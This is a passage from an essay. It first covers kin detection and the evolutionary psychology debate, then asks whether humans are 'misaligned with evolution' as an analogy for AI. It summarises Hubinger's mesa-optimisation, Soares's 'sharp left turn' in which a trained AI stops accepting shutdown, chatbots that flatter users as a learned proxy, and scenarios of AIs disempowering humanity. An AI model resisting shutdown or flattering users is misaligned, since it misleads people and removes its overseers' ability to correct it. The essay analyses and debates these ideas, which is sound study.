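|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism (favours and kidney) | 287 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
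| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 74 | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust rating (men) | 246 | 0.24 | −0.18 |
| Disgust ranking (both sexes) | 243 | 0.33 | −0.10 |

Without the newborn cue, people who had lived with a sibling for longer were more willing to help and more averse to incest. With the cue, the number of years no longer predicted either, and participants were highly altruistic even towards siblings they had spent little time with. It took roughly 14 to 18 years of living together to produce the same response as the newborn cue. If each cue affected behaviour separately, both should have had some effect when both were present. The newborn cue instead cancelled the effect of years lived together, which suggests that the brain combines the cues before they affect behaviour, as the researchers had predicted. The difference between the two columns is clearer for altruism and disgust than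 for moral opposition, where the sample was small.

Other explanations for the effect of living together fit less well. Years spent living with a sibling of the same sex did not predict disapproval of incest (the correlation was −0.01), as we would expect them to if people from stable or religious families simply lived with their siblings for longer and also disapproved more of incest. Years together also did not predict how generous people said they were in general.

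The most relevant comparison is among people who knew that an older sibling was adopted or a stepsibling, and so had no reason to believe they shared genes. The longer they had lived with that sibling, the more they helped (a correlation of 0.38) and, among the men, the more disgust they felt (0.47). These figures come from only 22 and 16 sibling pairs, so they are weak evidence by themselves. Under Hamilton's rule, helping an adopted brother has no benefit through relatedness, because *r* is zero. People still feel inclined to help because they are responding to cues that used to indicate shared genes.

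Lieberman and colleagues conclude that the cues override people's beliefs about relatedness when the two conflict. Their evidence supports this better for incest aversion than for altruism. Among younger siblings, beliefs about relatedness did not predict any of the aversion measures once the researchers controlled for years lived together. Beliefs did predict altruism, with a correlation of 0.29, while the effect of years together on altruism fell to a marginal 0.12. So what people believe about relatedness seems to affect whom they help, even if it does little to change whom they find disgusting as a partner. The study is correlational and relies on self-reports, and nobody directly observed mothers caring for newborns.

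### Unrelated children who grow up together

Edward Westermarck, a Finnish anthropologist, proposed in 1891 that people who live closely together as children lose sexual interest in each other. Researchers later tested this in two places where unrelated children were raised together. In Israeli kibbutzim, small groups of boys and girls from different families spent their days together in communal nurseries from infancy, and Joseph Shepher studied whom they married. In Taiwan, some families took in a young girl as a future wife for their son and raised the two together, and Arthur Wolf studied how these marriages turned out.

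According to Lieberman and colleagues' summary of this research, unrelated people who had grown up together married each other less often or, if their families arranged the marriage, had fewer children and more divorce and infidelity. These results measure desire only indirectly, since a Taiwanese wife who had lived since childhood as the least important member of her husband's household could have had other reasons to be unhappy. But the kibbutz and the Taiwanese household had little in common apart from the shared childhood, so it is harder to find another explanation for both results.

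Tooby and Cosmides use the kibbutz to contrast the two research programmes. A researcher who expects people to maximise their present fitness would ask how avoiding one's nursery companions as mates leads to more descendants. She could propose and test the idea that strangers make better mates because they are easier to deceive, and if that failed, she could always propose another. Tooby and Cosmides instead explain the avoidance by a mechanism that prevented incest when children who grew up together were usually relatives. Their explanation does not depend on whether the avoidance raises or lowers fitness today.

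### The behavioural ecologists' reply

Paul Turke, whose fieldwork on Ifaluk appeared in the previous section, answered the critics in 1990. According to Symons, Turke argued that studies of reproductive success had always aimed to shed light on the mind. The mechanism he proposed was consciousness, by which he meant an ability to imagine scenarios and combine information from more specialised mechanisms. He thought it evolved because culture kept producing new social situations. If he was right, this ability would explain the flexibility that human behavioural ecologists assume.

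Alexander makes a similar case in *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms*, but accepts that people may pursue goals several steps removed from reproduction. Someone may sincerely deny any interest in having descendants but want a good reputation, which tends to lead to power, then to wealth, and then to the means to raise children. Alexander thinks this chain has mostly held because the environment that shaped the human mind consisted mainly of other people. He argues that this environment has changed less since the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago, than critics assume.

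He also objects to the demand that researchers begin with mechanisms. Selection affects mechanisms only through behaviour, so he thinks researchers have to study behaviour and its effects before guessing at its causes. He complained that Symons had criticised others for neglecting mechanisms without describing any himself. The kin detection study, published 17 years later, partly meets this complaint, because Lieberman and colleagues described a mechanism in enough detail to make predictions that could fail.

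Symons thought that the fieldwork Turke defended couldn't do this. Turke had taken the finding that fierce Yanomamö men have more children as evidence that striving for a fierce reputation is a conditional adaptation, one that operates only in the right circumstances. Symons pointed out that Napoleon Chagnon, who collected the data, compared men who had killed with men who had not, and that the result fits almost any psychology. The men might have a specific adaptation for fierceness or just copy whoever is successful. If killers had turned out to have fewer children, nobody would have concluded that humans don't copy successful people.

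The most serious charge against the critics is that they can invoke mismatch after the fact. They can call a behaviour an adaptation if it raises fitness, and say that the environment has changed if it lowers fitness. The biologist Austin Hughes called explaining present behaviour by past advantages "very weak methodologically". Turke objected that the past cannot be observed, and that critics tended to describe it as much more uniform than it was.

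Tooby and Cosmides answer that a statistical composite can include any amount of variation, and that difficulty in observing the past doesn't justify substituting the present for it. This seems right, but it doesn't stop anyone from inventing a convenient past. Researchers can guard against that by naming the cue beforehand and predicting what will happen when it misleads. Westermarck's hypothesis meets this standard because he published it before the first kibbutz existed, but many popular claims about Stone Age minds in modern offices don't. Symons accuses the other side of searching for a hidden benefit whenever behaviour looks bad for fitness, and that seems fair too.

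The two camps have since moved closer together. Brown and Richerson (2014) report that many researchers on evolution and human behaviour, especially younger ones, no longer see themselves as working in separate fields and think the old disputes are being resolved.

### Evidence that could separate the views

Adaptive behaviour in a new setting doesn't show whether people are tracking fitness or acting on evolved desires. Turke cites work by John and Stamati Crook, who concluded that marriages of one woman to several husbands promoted fitness under some Tibetan conditions. These conditions included landed estates, inheritance by the eldest son and taxation, none of which is old enough to have shaped a psychological adaptation. People might have chosen these marriages because they can track fitness in new circumstances, or because they wanted to keep enough land to feed their children, a desire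 that could be very old.

Flexibility can't settle the question either, because both sides accept that people learn. They disagree about what guides the learning. A hunter may learn from experience which valley yields the most meat, and a young man may copy the habits of whoever has the highest standing. Both can change their methods, but they still judge success by meat or standing. Their behaviour will track fitness as long as meat and standing do. If that link broke, they would keep pursuing the same things. To track fitness again, they would have to notice the change and adopt different goals.

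The useful cases are therefore ones where responding to an old cue now lowers fitness, and where people have had the time and information to adjust. The Efe smokers and the kibbutz children both behaved as we would expect from the cue. Someone who thinks minds are flexible could reply that tobacco was too recent for the Efe to have adjusted, or that kibbutz teenagers had plenty of other potential partners and lost little by ignoring a few.

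DNA tests now allow a cleaner comparison, because some adults learn from them that a brother or sister they grew up with is not a genetic relative. If people act on childhood cues, their aversion to incest should stay about the same after learning this. If they respond to relatedness itself, that aversion should weaken, and so should their willingness to make sacrifices that the sibling will never return. Judging by the questionnaire results, the disgust would probably remain, but people might become somewhat less generous towards the sibling.

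Family size tests this view on a far larger scale. Symons points out that people in industrial societies knowingly have far fewer children than they could, even though they can see couples of ordinary means raising very large families. A couple who could raise six children but have one have the information that a fitness-tracking mind would need, and they use it, along with contraception, to have the family they want.

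## The view that humans are misaligned with evolution

Some AI researchers see the same couple as a warning about machines. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies, yet it produced people who can satisfy their desires while leaving few. If companies build AI systems through a similar search, the systems may also end up with goals other than the one the search rewarded. As a list of premises, the argument runs like this:

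1. Natural selection kept or discarded designs according to their inclusive fitness.
2. It produced human brains, which make plans to reach goals.
3. Those goals are things like food, sex, status and children, which went along with fitness in ancestral conditions, and not fitness itself.
4. Training an AI resembles natural selection in the ways that made this possible.
5. As an AI becomes more capable, its abilities will carry over to new situations, but its alignment with its makers' aims will not.
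6. A very capable AI with goals that differ from its makers' will bring about a disastrous future.

The first three premises support a weak conclusion, that a search can select for one measure and produce a mind with other goals. The strong conclusion, that advanced AI will turn out this way by default, with disastrous results, also needs the other three. The fifth matters most because it gives a reason to expect this mismatch rather than just consider it possible.

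### One case is enough for the weak conclusion

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution only to support the weak conclusion. In a footnote, they doubt that their analogy would survive intense scrutiny, but they also call it "to some extent, an existence proof", which needs only one case. They say that people tend not to care how common their alleles are, and so can do very badly by evolution's measure when they act in new ways. Some critics reply that humans have done very well by that measure, but the weak conclusion requires only that human goals differ from it.

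Hubinger and colleagues call a system pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but would differ from it in some other environment. They leave open how often training produces mesa-optimisers of any kind, and say that researchers understand the conditions for this very poorly.

The example has since entered university teaching. In *Deep Learning for Physicists*, lecture notes based on a course at Queen Mary University of London, Hanada (2026) calls humans "a famous example" of a mesa-optimiser whose objectives no longer match those of the process that produced it. He mentions contraception and the taste for sweet food, and compares both to an image classifier that has learned to label white animals as dogs. That rule works as long as it fits the training pictures, but the training doesn't guarantee that it will work on others.

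### Instincts came before planning

Writers who apply this argument to AI add a point about timing to the reasons for proxies given in the previous section. Two of them are Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a long online supplement. One page of the supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, discusses why squirrels hoard nuts.

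A squirrel that wanted descendants could store nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in spring, but it would need a brain that understands how winter, food and mating are connected. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive winters long before they could have had such a brain, and even a slight urge to hide nuts helped immediately. The urge works rather badly, and a squirrel with a plan might choose better hiding places. In the few studies the supplement mentions, squirrels lost more than 70 per cent of the nuts they hid, apparently because they forgot where most of them were.

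Yudkowsky and Soares give the same account of human taste. Selection could link the taste of sugar to an existing reward system. Making people enjoy nutrition itself would have required genes for a concept of health, for knowledge of which foods are healthy, and for linking that knowledge to appetite. By the time human brains could think about nutrition, the appetite for sugar was already there. They concede in the supplement that knowing about nutrition sometimes changes what people eat.

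Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) that he knows his sex drive evolved because sex led to reproduction, but this knowledge does not make him want reproduction instead. He does also want children, but because he likes children and feels vague moral obligations about them, and he has no wish to donate to hundreds of sperm banks. He regards these motives, like his sex drive, as proxies for reproduction, though perhaps slightly more robust ones. Such proxies would not easily explain someone who did donate to hundreds of sperm banks purely to increase their genes' share of the next generation, so his account does not fit all possible evidence.

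According to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI's parameters during training, also tends to settle on whatever most easily improves behaviour. Training data may fit both "do what is genuinely helpful" and "do what makes people say you are helpful". Yudkowsky and Soares think chatbots that flatter users have learned something like the second, much as squirrels acquired an urge to hoard.

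Flattery is an imperfect parallel, though. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish inner misalignment from outer misalignment, in which the base objective differs from what the programmers intended. If people reward flattery during training, a chatbot that flatters them is doing what the measure favours, so the fault is in the measure. The human case is supposed to be different, because people don't pursue the measure at all. The timing also differs, since an AI that has learned from human writing may have a concept of helpfulness before anyone rewards it for being helpful.

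### Soares's three offers

Soares noticed that arguments about people's goals kept getting mixed up with arguments about AI, so he separated them in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, which he posted on the Alignment Forum as So8res in October 2022. His first claim is that people do not literally optimise for inclusive fitness and regularly trade it off against other things they value. He hopes nobody will dispute this. His second claim, which he expects to be more controversial, is that if an AI's objectives included goodness in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He also thinks AIs won't share the universe cooperatively with people, but he does not defend that view in the essay.

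To support the first claim, he asks readers to consider three offers.

Soares imagines an offer to replace your enjoyment of scenery and art with a module that does the same work by calculation. Enjoying certain landscapes may have led our ancestors to settle in safe places with plenty of food. The module would calculate where to settle, taking more of the future into account. In case potential partners would find you dull afterwards, the offer includes just enough extra attractiveness to compensate. A person who wanted only fitness would accept. Soares would refuse, and he asks readers who would also refuse whether they would do so because they expect fewer descendants or because they are attached to their enjoyment of beauty.

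If they are defending the enjoyment, fitness is not their only goal, though it could still be one. They may also have other reasons to refuse. Few people would let a stranger alter their brain, and even a fitness maximiser would want proof that the module worked.

Soares himself raises the objection that selection would already have found any psychologically small change that greatly increased fitness. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, doubted this in a comment on Soares's essay, arguing that selection cannot directly adjust high-level traits, such as how ready someone is to cheat given what they know about their resources and opportunities. If Turner is right, selection may have missed large improvements, and the module is more plausible than it sounds.

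**Children without genomes.** Most parents love their children, but Soares asks whether they care that the children have genomes, and whether they would protest that moving their children to silicon destroyed almost everything of value. Another page of the book's supplement, *A lot of people want kids*, describes a hypothetical treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery, preventing all illness and extending healthy life without changing the personality. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it, and that nearly everyone would eventually use it if it proved cheap and reliable.

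After this treatment, a child would carry none of its parents' gene copies. Someone who cared only about gene copies would find that as bad as the child's death. If parents would welcome the treatment, they love the child rather than the gene copies. This fits the finding that people who grow up with an adopted sibling tend to treat that sibling as family.

Turner objects that the example depends on what "fitness" means. Every child in our ancestry had a DNA genome, so selection never distinguished between copying DNA and copying the same information in another material. If fitness includes information in any material, silicon children who kept their inherited information could count as a success. Soares agrees that there is no fact about which kind of fitness evolution "wanted". He thinks this makes matters worse, because an AI could find human wishes just as indeterminate, and might not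 care about them even if they were clear.

Turner is right that the example doesn't show parents failing by every definition of fitness. But their delight would probably not depend on whether the new machinery preserved the old sequence, so the broader definition doesn't describe their goal either. A bigger weakness of the example is that we can only guess how parents would react to a technology nobody has.

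**A perfect replacement.** In the last offer, you die now and something else uses your atoms to promote the inclusive fitness of your genes as effectively as possible. This would be about the best offer a pure fitness maximiser could get. Most people would find it horrifying, but they would also refuse to die for many things they do care about. A mother who wants her children to flourish more than anything else might still refuse to die and be replaced by a perfect guardian.

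Soares tries to rule this out by saying that he would gladly accept if the replacement pursued his own "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what he would want if he knew more and had thought for longer. But he adds that he would expect to come back to life before long, which makes the comparison less convincing, because a machine devoted to his genes would have no particular reason to revive him.

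All three offers are about the goal claim. They don't test the as-if claim, because a mind could behave like a fitness maximiser in every situation its ancestors faced and still refuse all three. People's reactions to such odd cases are also weak evidence about what they would do, and even weaker evidence about how they behave now.

Everyday behaviour is better evidence. *A lot of people want kids* points out that sperm and egg banks pay their donors, but people who wanted to spread their genes would pay the banks. People compete much harder for promotions and places at prestigious universities than for the chance to donate. The page also claims that most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. However, it gives no figures, and the rulers Laura Betzig studied did use their power to gain access to large numbers of women.

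Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a handful of people may care deeply about spreading their genes. They suspect that others who seem to want this are actually trying to outdo other people, and would compete over DNA-free children if everyone had those. Alex Flint, who also commented on Soares's essay, thinks people can partly acquire a goal that they wrongly believe they already have. Someone who mistakenly believes at twenty that he ultimately values money may act more and more as if he did. Similarly, a person who decided that only descendants mattered might become somewhat more like a fitness maximiser, although selection never gave them that goal.

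### Why abilities might carry over when alignment does not

The offers support only the weak conclusion, but two essays from 2022 argue for a stronger one. In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) lists reasons to expect that AI much smarter than people would kill everyone. One item, in the edition on MIRI's website, stays close to the weak conclusion. He argues that training a system very hard on an exact measure does not make it represent that measure internally and keep pursuing it in new environments. His example is humans, the only known case in which an outer search produced general intelligence, who don't explicitly pursue inclusive fitness. He thinks this is enough to rule out any plan that relies on an AI absorbing its training objective.

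He then argues that the world corrects beliefs in a way that it does not correct goals. A hunter who is wrong about where deer drink comes home with nothing, whether he wanted the meat for his children or for his reputation. But a forager who wants sweetness and one who wants nutrition will both eat ripe fruit, and they do equally well as long as fruit is the sweetest food available. Many different goals can therefore lead to the same success, while accurate beliefs all have to match the same world. In Yudkowsky's view, this is why humans' abilities extended as far as landing on the Moon while their behaviour drifted away from fitness.

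He also thinks the human case shows that the change can come late and suddenly. By his rough chronology, farming appeared about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human abilities, and even then people did not immediately stop serving fitness. Contraception came near the end, along with a burst of other technology. Selection takes hundreds of generations to spread a slightly better allele, so it has had almost no time to respond to the contraceptive pill, which has existed for two or three generations. Yudkowsky expects that if an AI's abilities grew just as quickly compared with its developers' ability to correct it, many safeguards would fail at about the same time.

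In *A central AI alignment problem*, also from 2022, Soares calls such a moment a "sharp left turn". He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems follow objectives described in English, let designated characters remove them from a game, leave Minecraft's landscape intact and answer moral questions correctly, so OpenMind's staff decide that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes able to master subjects like physics and bioengineering, far beyond anything in its training. It still reasons accurately, as it was trained to, but its training to accept being shut down no longer works, because a system can do more for almost any goal if it keeps running.

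Soares explains the difference by comparing good reasoning to a well. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so a system that improves enough will slide into the well from almost any starting point. But sliding in doesn't determine what the system uses its reasoning for, and he thinks no similar well pulls its goals towards those of its makers.

Human history supports part of this. People's abilities spread far beyond anything selection had tested, and greater intelligence did not make them want fitness. But their old desires stayed much the same, even as the connection between those desires and fitness weakened. As Soares says, clever people want more accurate beliefs but show no interest in removing their enjoyment of a good meal so that they can eat purely for fitness. In the OpenMind story, by contrast, the trained behaviour itself does not last.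 Soares might reply that accepting shutdown is more like a reflex than a desire, and that better reasoning overrides reflexes. The human case could equally suggest that the values an AI acquires in training will last, which would be good if developers could instil the right ones and very bad if they couldn't.

A single case is also thin support for a claim about what usually happens. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating the chance that an event will recur, gives

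(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

after *s* occurrences in *n* trials. For one occurrence in one trial the answer is two thirds, and even this assumes that training an AI is another trial of the same kind. Yudkowsky complains that sceptics ignore "our one data point" in favour of cases where no outer search produced a general intelligence, and the complaint has some force. But he and Soares are far more than two-thirds confident, and the rest of their confidence has to come from their theory about how beliefs and goals develop.

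That theory is hard to test in advance. Soares isn't reassured when current AI systems answer moral questions well. Chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, he says, but this would not make enhanced chimpanzees more likely to give up hunger and eat only for fitness. He admits that, inconveniently, people who doubt his view now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could AI systems that passed certain thresholds of ability without a left turn, but he cannot say beforehand which thresholds would count.

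### From different goals to disaster

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude without qualification that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). In his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes their claims that the link between a creature's training and its eventual behaviour "can get pretty twisted and complex" and that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

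In a comment on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, a reader defending the book recalled one of its examples. Someone who knew only what our ancestors needed to eat could not have predicted that their descendants would like ice cream rather than raw bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt. The reader took this to be a point about details, and added that some things about human tastes are predictable. A liking for sugar, fat and salt was a reasonable guess. This matters for the strong conclusion, because an AI whose values people could predict that well might be strange without being dangerous.

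Yudkowsky and Soares reply that powerful technology makes small differences large. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small gap between taste and health became a big one when people invented Oreos and Doritos. Suppose a forager can choose between tubers (sweetness 1, nutrition 4), berries (sweetness 5, nutrition 6) and honey (sweetness 9, nutrition 8). If she picks the sweetest food, she also gets the most nutritious. If a soft drink with sweetness 10 and nutrition 1 becomes available, she picks that instead, and her nutrition falls from 8 to 1 although her tastes have not changed.

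In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares argues more generally that the best option by any standard often lies at an extreme, and that standards that agree about ordinary options tend to disagree about extreme ones. Turner thinks this argument proves too much. He imagines a copy of himself who differs only in valuing coffee at $40 a month, and asks whether the two would be at odds if one gained enormous power. Presumably they wouldn't, because the copy would spend a trivial sum on coffee and use everything else as Turner would.

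The two examples differ in how the goals are related. The forager uses sweetness as a stand-in for nutrition, and in any new food sweetness may not indicate nutrition. Turner's copy has the same values as Turner, plus a small one with a limit. An AI whose values differed from ours only as the copy's differ from Turner's would be fairly safe, so the strong conclusion is justified only if there is reason to expect a difference like the forager's.

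*A lot of people want kids* argues that if AIs cared about kindness only as people care about fitness, they would eventually invent the kindness equivalents of contraception and DNA-free children, which would satisfy whatever the AIs had learned to want without providing what humans valued. Some readers hope that AIs would care about people a little, as people care a little about having children, and would leave humans some share of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this, and add that the outcome would still be very bad even if a few humans survived on a small preserve while AIs spent nearly everything else on something pointless.

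Soares also expects human values to be harder to instil in an AI than a desire for fitness would have been to instil in humans, because human values are much more complex. Turner answers that complexity depends on what is doing the learning. People end up with human values, so at least one kind of mind forms them easily, and the fact that humans don't desire fitness does not tell us whether a trained AI could form human values easily too.

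## The view that humans are not misaligned with evolution

Some AI safety writers reject this warning because they think it misdescribes the human case. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that humans are an enormous success by any reasonable evolutionary measure. Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, argues that natural selection never had a constant target for humans to miss. These arguments are hard to reconcile, because if Sotala is right, there may be no single measure by which humans could have succeeded.

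### Success measured in copies

Cannell takes the base objective to be something like the number of copies of the genes that define a species. By that measure, he puts humans more than 10,000 times ahead of a typical great ape species, and he thinks no species has ever risen faster. There are about 8 billion people, so they would outnumber a great ape species of 300,000 by about 27,000 to one.

Cannell accuses Soares of a "naive engineer fallacy" for criticising one detail of the brain's design, that people don't consciously pursue fitness, while ignoring how well the design has performed. He doubts that a brain running on about 20 watts could do better by reasoning explicitly about its genes, so he regards a mind that pursues many proxies for fitness as good engineering. He also thinks people are closer to wanting fitness than Soares allows, and cites the old instruction to "be fruitful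 and multiply" and aristocrats' long-standing concern with bloodlines. He adds that if other motives for having children failed too often, the genes of people who deliberately sought descendants would become more common.

Cannell also argues that if intelligence above a certain level usually broke the connection between minds and reproduction, some earlier species would have developed technology and then died out because its members stopped having young. Scientists might have found traces of intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly went extinct, or the ruins of cities built by early relatives of the elephant. They have found nothing of the kind. Cannell concedes that nobody would be here to discuss the matter if our own lineage had died out in this way, but we could still have found the remains of others.

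The missing ruins are weak evidence, though. A commenter on Cannell's essay pointed out that intelligence of this kind may be so rare that no other species on Earth ever reached it. Or a species that reaches it may soon abandon biology altogether, in which case there would only ever be one such transition and we would be in the middle of it. Cannell, like Yudkowsky, is arguing from humans as the only known case.

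Cannell also sets a low bar for success, counting a species as a failure only if it dies out or comes close. Another commenter guessed that the future would contain about 1 per cent of the copies that a species devoted to copying itself could make, and asked whether that was a success. Cannell answered that we don't call someone with $100 billion a failure at being rich just because the greatest possible fortune might be $100 trillion. He would count it as a partial success even if the future held a few million people, in bodies or in detailed simulations.

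By the same standard, an AI that kept a few million humans on a reserve and used the rest of the universe for something else would be a partial success. Yudkowsky and Soares think that outcome would be very bad. Cannell's argument is therefore more relevant to their prediction that everyone will die than to their claim that an AI with slightly wrong goals would waste most of what people value.

### Selection for existence

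In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, reaches a similar conclusion using a broader measure. She responds to the usual complaint that if we cared about spreading our genes, this rich period would be full of families with fifty children. She argues that selection in its broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including genes that help their carriers survive and reproduce, ideas that people remember, tools that are easy to copy and rocks at the bottoms of mountains.

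Grace thinks humanity is doing astonishingly well if judged by existence. She gives it a decent chance of lasting for a very long time and spreading to other galaxies, even though people act on urges that suited conditions 200,000 years ago. She admits that this standard may not match the dictionary definition of natural selection, and that humanity has a large chance of destroying itself first.

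Her measure is too easy to satisfy. A rock at the bottom of a mountain scores well without having any goals. One reader noted that the universe may end in a cold, uniform state that lasts longer than anything before it, so almost any process could eventually count as aligned with existence. Another observed that surviving and settling the galaxy would help with nearly any aim. If so, we would expect a species with almost any goals to try both, and its success would be weak evidence that its goals matched the process that produced it.

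An AI that was very good at continuing to exist would satisfy Grace's measure even if it did nothing its makers wanted.

### Copies and shares

A commenter called TekhneMakre objected to Cannell's measure on different grounds. TekhneMakre argued that natural selection favours alleles for increasing their share of the gene pool (their relative frequency), not for being numerous.

Price's equation, given earlier, expresses the change in an allele's frequency as a sum divided by *w̄*, the average number of offspring. If everyone had twice as many offspring, the sum and *w̄* would both double, and the change in frequency would be the same. A population explosion therefore does not affect which alleles selection favours, unless it also changes how well some carriers reproduce compared with others.

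TekhneMakre illustrated the point with an allele that helps its carriers slightly and harms everyone. To put numbers on it, suppose that each individual in a population has one copy of a gene and would normally leave one offspring. Carriers of a new allele leave 5 per cent more offspring than non-carriers. But the allele also does something harmful, such as fouling the water, which multiplies everyone's number of offspring by 1 − 0.2*p*, where *p* is its frequency. The average fitness of the population is then

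*w̄* = (1 + 0.05*p*)(1 − 0.2*p*)

| Frequency of the allele | Offspring per carrier | Offspring per non-carrier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.84 | – | 0.84 |

In every row that has both types, carriers leave 5 per cent more offspring than their neighbours, so the allele keeps spreading until everyone has it. Average fitness ends at 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84, and the population then shrinks by 16 per cent each generation. The allele takes about 190 generations to go from 1 to 99 per cent. If nothing else raised the number of offspring, a population of a billion would fall below 200 by then.

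Selection would remove an allele with the opposite effects. If its carriers left 5 per cent fewer offspring than their neighbours but its presence helped everyone, it would disappear even though the population would be larger with it. The idea that selection favours total numbers therefore gives the wrong prediction in both cases.

TekhneMakre adds that selection comes closer to favouring higher numbers when a species has plenty of room to grow, but that the species soon fills the space, and after that more copies of one allele mean fewer of another. The LessWrong post *Does natural selection, in general, really go by inclusive relative reproductive fitness?* argues that relative fitness is the target only in species that reproduce sexually. Humans reproduce sexually, so this argument would not support applying Cannell's measure to them.

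Cannell's main answer was that the choice of measure doesn't matter, because humans have succeeded by any reasonable one. This is wrong for relative frequency. The shares of all the alleles of a gene always add up to 100 per cent, whether the population is a thousand or 8 billion, so humanity as a whole can't do well or badly by this measure. Only particular alleles or people can, relative to others. TekhneMakre's complaint was that individual people pass up obvious opportunities to increase the share of their own genes, often knowingly.

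### Gene drives

The alleles mentioned earlier that get into more than half of a male's sperm are a natural example. They are called gene drives, and they spread while harming the animals that carry them. In house mice, a group of linked genes called the *t* haplotype does this by poisoning sperm. When a male has one copy, it damages the sperm that lack it and protects the sperm that carry it.

Suppose an ordinary male mouse has ten pups, and a given allele reaches five of them. A gene drive might reduce the number of pups to eight but reach 90 per cent of them, an average of 7.2 copies. The drive spreads even though the male has fewer descendants and the population may shrink if the drive becomes common.

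One critic thought that cases of population collapse refuted TekhneMakre's measure. An allele that reduced a population from a million to ten, but was present in all ten, would get the highest possible score. If it wiped out the species, the measure would give no clear answer. The critic considered it obvious that extinction is commonly understood as an evolutionary failure.

The reply was to ask by what standard the result is bad. Extinction is bad for mice, but natural selection has no foresight to avoid it. An allele spreads because of its effects in each generation, even if those effects eventually wipe out the population that carries it. This seems right, and the awkward result comes from how selection works rather than from a fault in the measure.

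Cannell made a better point about TekhneMakre's harmful allele, arguing that if such alleles do too much damage, selection on larger units will favour defences against them. Genomes do contain many defences against genetic parasites. Some of these can evolve without any competition between species. A gene elsewhere in the mouse's genome gains nothing when half the sperm die, so a version of it that suppresses the drive can become more common. But selection between lineages happens too. Animals and plants that have lost sexual reproduction tend to have done so recently and to have close relatives that still reproduce sexually, which suggests that asexual lineages usually die out before long.

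Cannell is therefore right that whole lineages can succeed or fail. TekhneMakre answered that this kind of selection is far too weak to have produced the human brain. A species may last for a million years before it dies out or splits, while alleles within it compete in every generation. Cannell compared this with a large company, where most innovation may come from competition between employees although the company still pursues profit. But a company has managers who check the accounts and can stop employees from ruining it for their own advantage, and a species has no equivalent.

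### Individuals and the species

In October 2023 Cannell and TekhneMakre continued the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a written dialogue. TekhneMakre suggested that they were talking about two different processes. "General Evolution" is the tendency of any pattern that copies itself, such as a gene, an idea or a species, to become common. "Lineage Evolution" is the particular history that led from the first life to one living species. Humanity may look well matched to General Evolution because there are so many of us. But TekhneMakre thought the comparison with AI had to concern the lineage, because nearly all the selection that shaped human minds happened there.

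Cannell replied that the failures of individuals are irrelevant, because natural selection works by trying many variants and discarding most of them. In many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce. On his account, people who choose not to have children are like sea turtles that die on the beach, and the species can still do well.

TekhneMakre answered that it matters whether a childless individual would have reproduced if it had tried. Cannell disagreed, saying that the result for evolution is the same whether an animal dies young or chooses not to breed, and that the two cases differ only in which organ failed.

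Both are right, but about different claims. Cannell can ignore why somebody left no offspring when calculating how an allele's frequency changes. But the goal claim is about what individuals are trying to do, and the reason they left no offspring is most of the evidence for that. A male seal that loses every fight for mates and a man who has a vasectomy may leave the same number of young, but only the seal's behaviour looks like an attempt to reproduce.

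TekhneMakre offered four pieces of evidence that people aren't making this attempt:

- Few men are eager to donate sperm.
- Many people who could raise children have sex while taking care not to conceive.
- TekhneMakre, and presumably others, would be revolted by a future in which everyone was a copy of them.
- TekhneMakre and others hope to end a world in which the copying of DNA determines what survives.

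Cannell said that some people do work hard to spread their genes, such as men who go to great lengths to father children through sperm donation, some of whom have committed crimes to do it. TekhneMakre accepted these cases and added women who freely decide to have a dozen children, but thought such people were very rare. TekhneMakre did not count Elon Musk, whom Cannell had also cited, because Musk could have far more children by donating sperm if that were his aim.

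Cannell and TekhneMakre also disagreed about whether the future is relevant. Cannell said that only the past is evidence, and that predicting human extinction in an argument about whether AI will cause extinction is circular. This is a fair objection to anyone who assumes disaster in order to prove it, but it doesn't work against TekhneMakre's last two pieces of evidence, since what people say they want now is evidence about what they want now. TekhneMakre also argued that population growth doesn't show what people want. Technology gives people power, which is useful for almost any purpose, and one effect so far has been more people. To find out what people want, we have to look at what they do once they have the power to choose.

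A species' evolutionary success is weak evidence about its goals. One of Cannell's defenders proposed measuring success by a species' total body mass, and conceded that cattle then beat humans, because humans breed them for food. Cattle's success depends on human goals, and nobody would infer from it that cattle have goals that match their fitness.

### What Cannell concludes about AI

Cannell thinks the best comparison is between the whole system of genetic evolution, which produced brains that learn, and the whole system of technological evolution, which is producing AI systems that learn. On this view, if the first worked out well for human genes, the second may work out about as well for humans.

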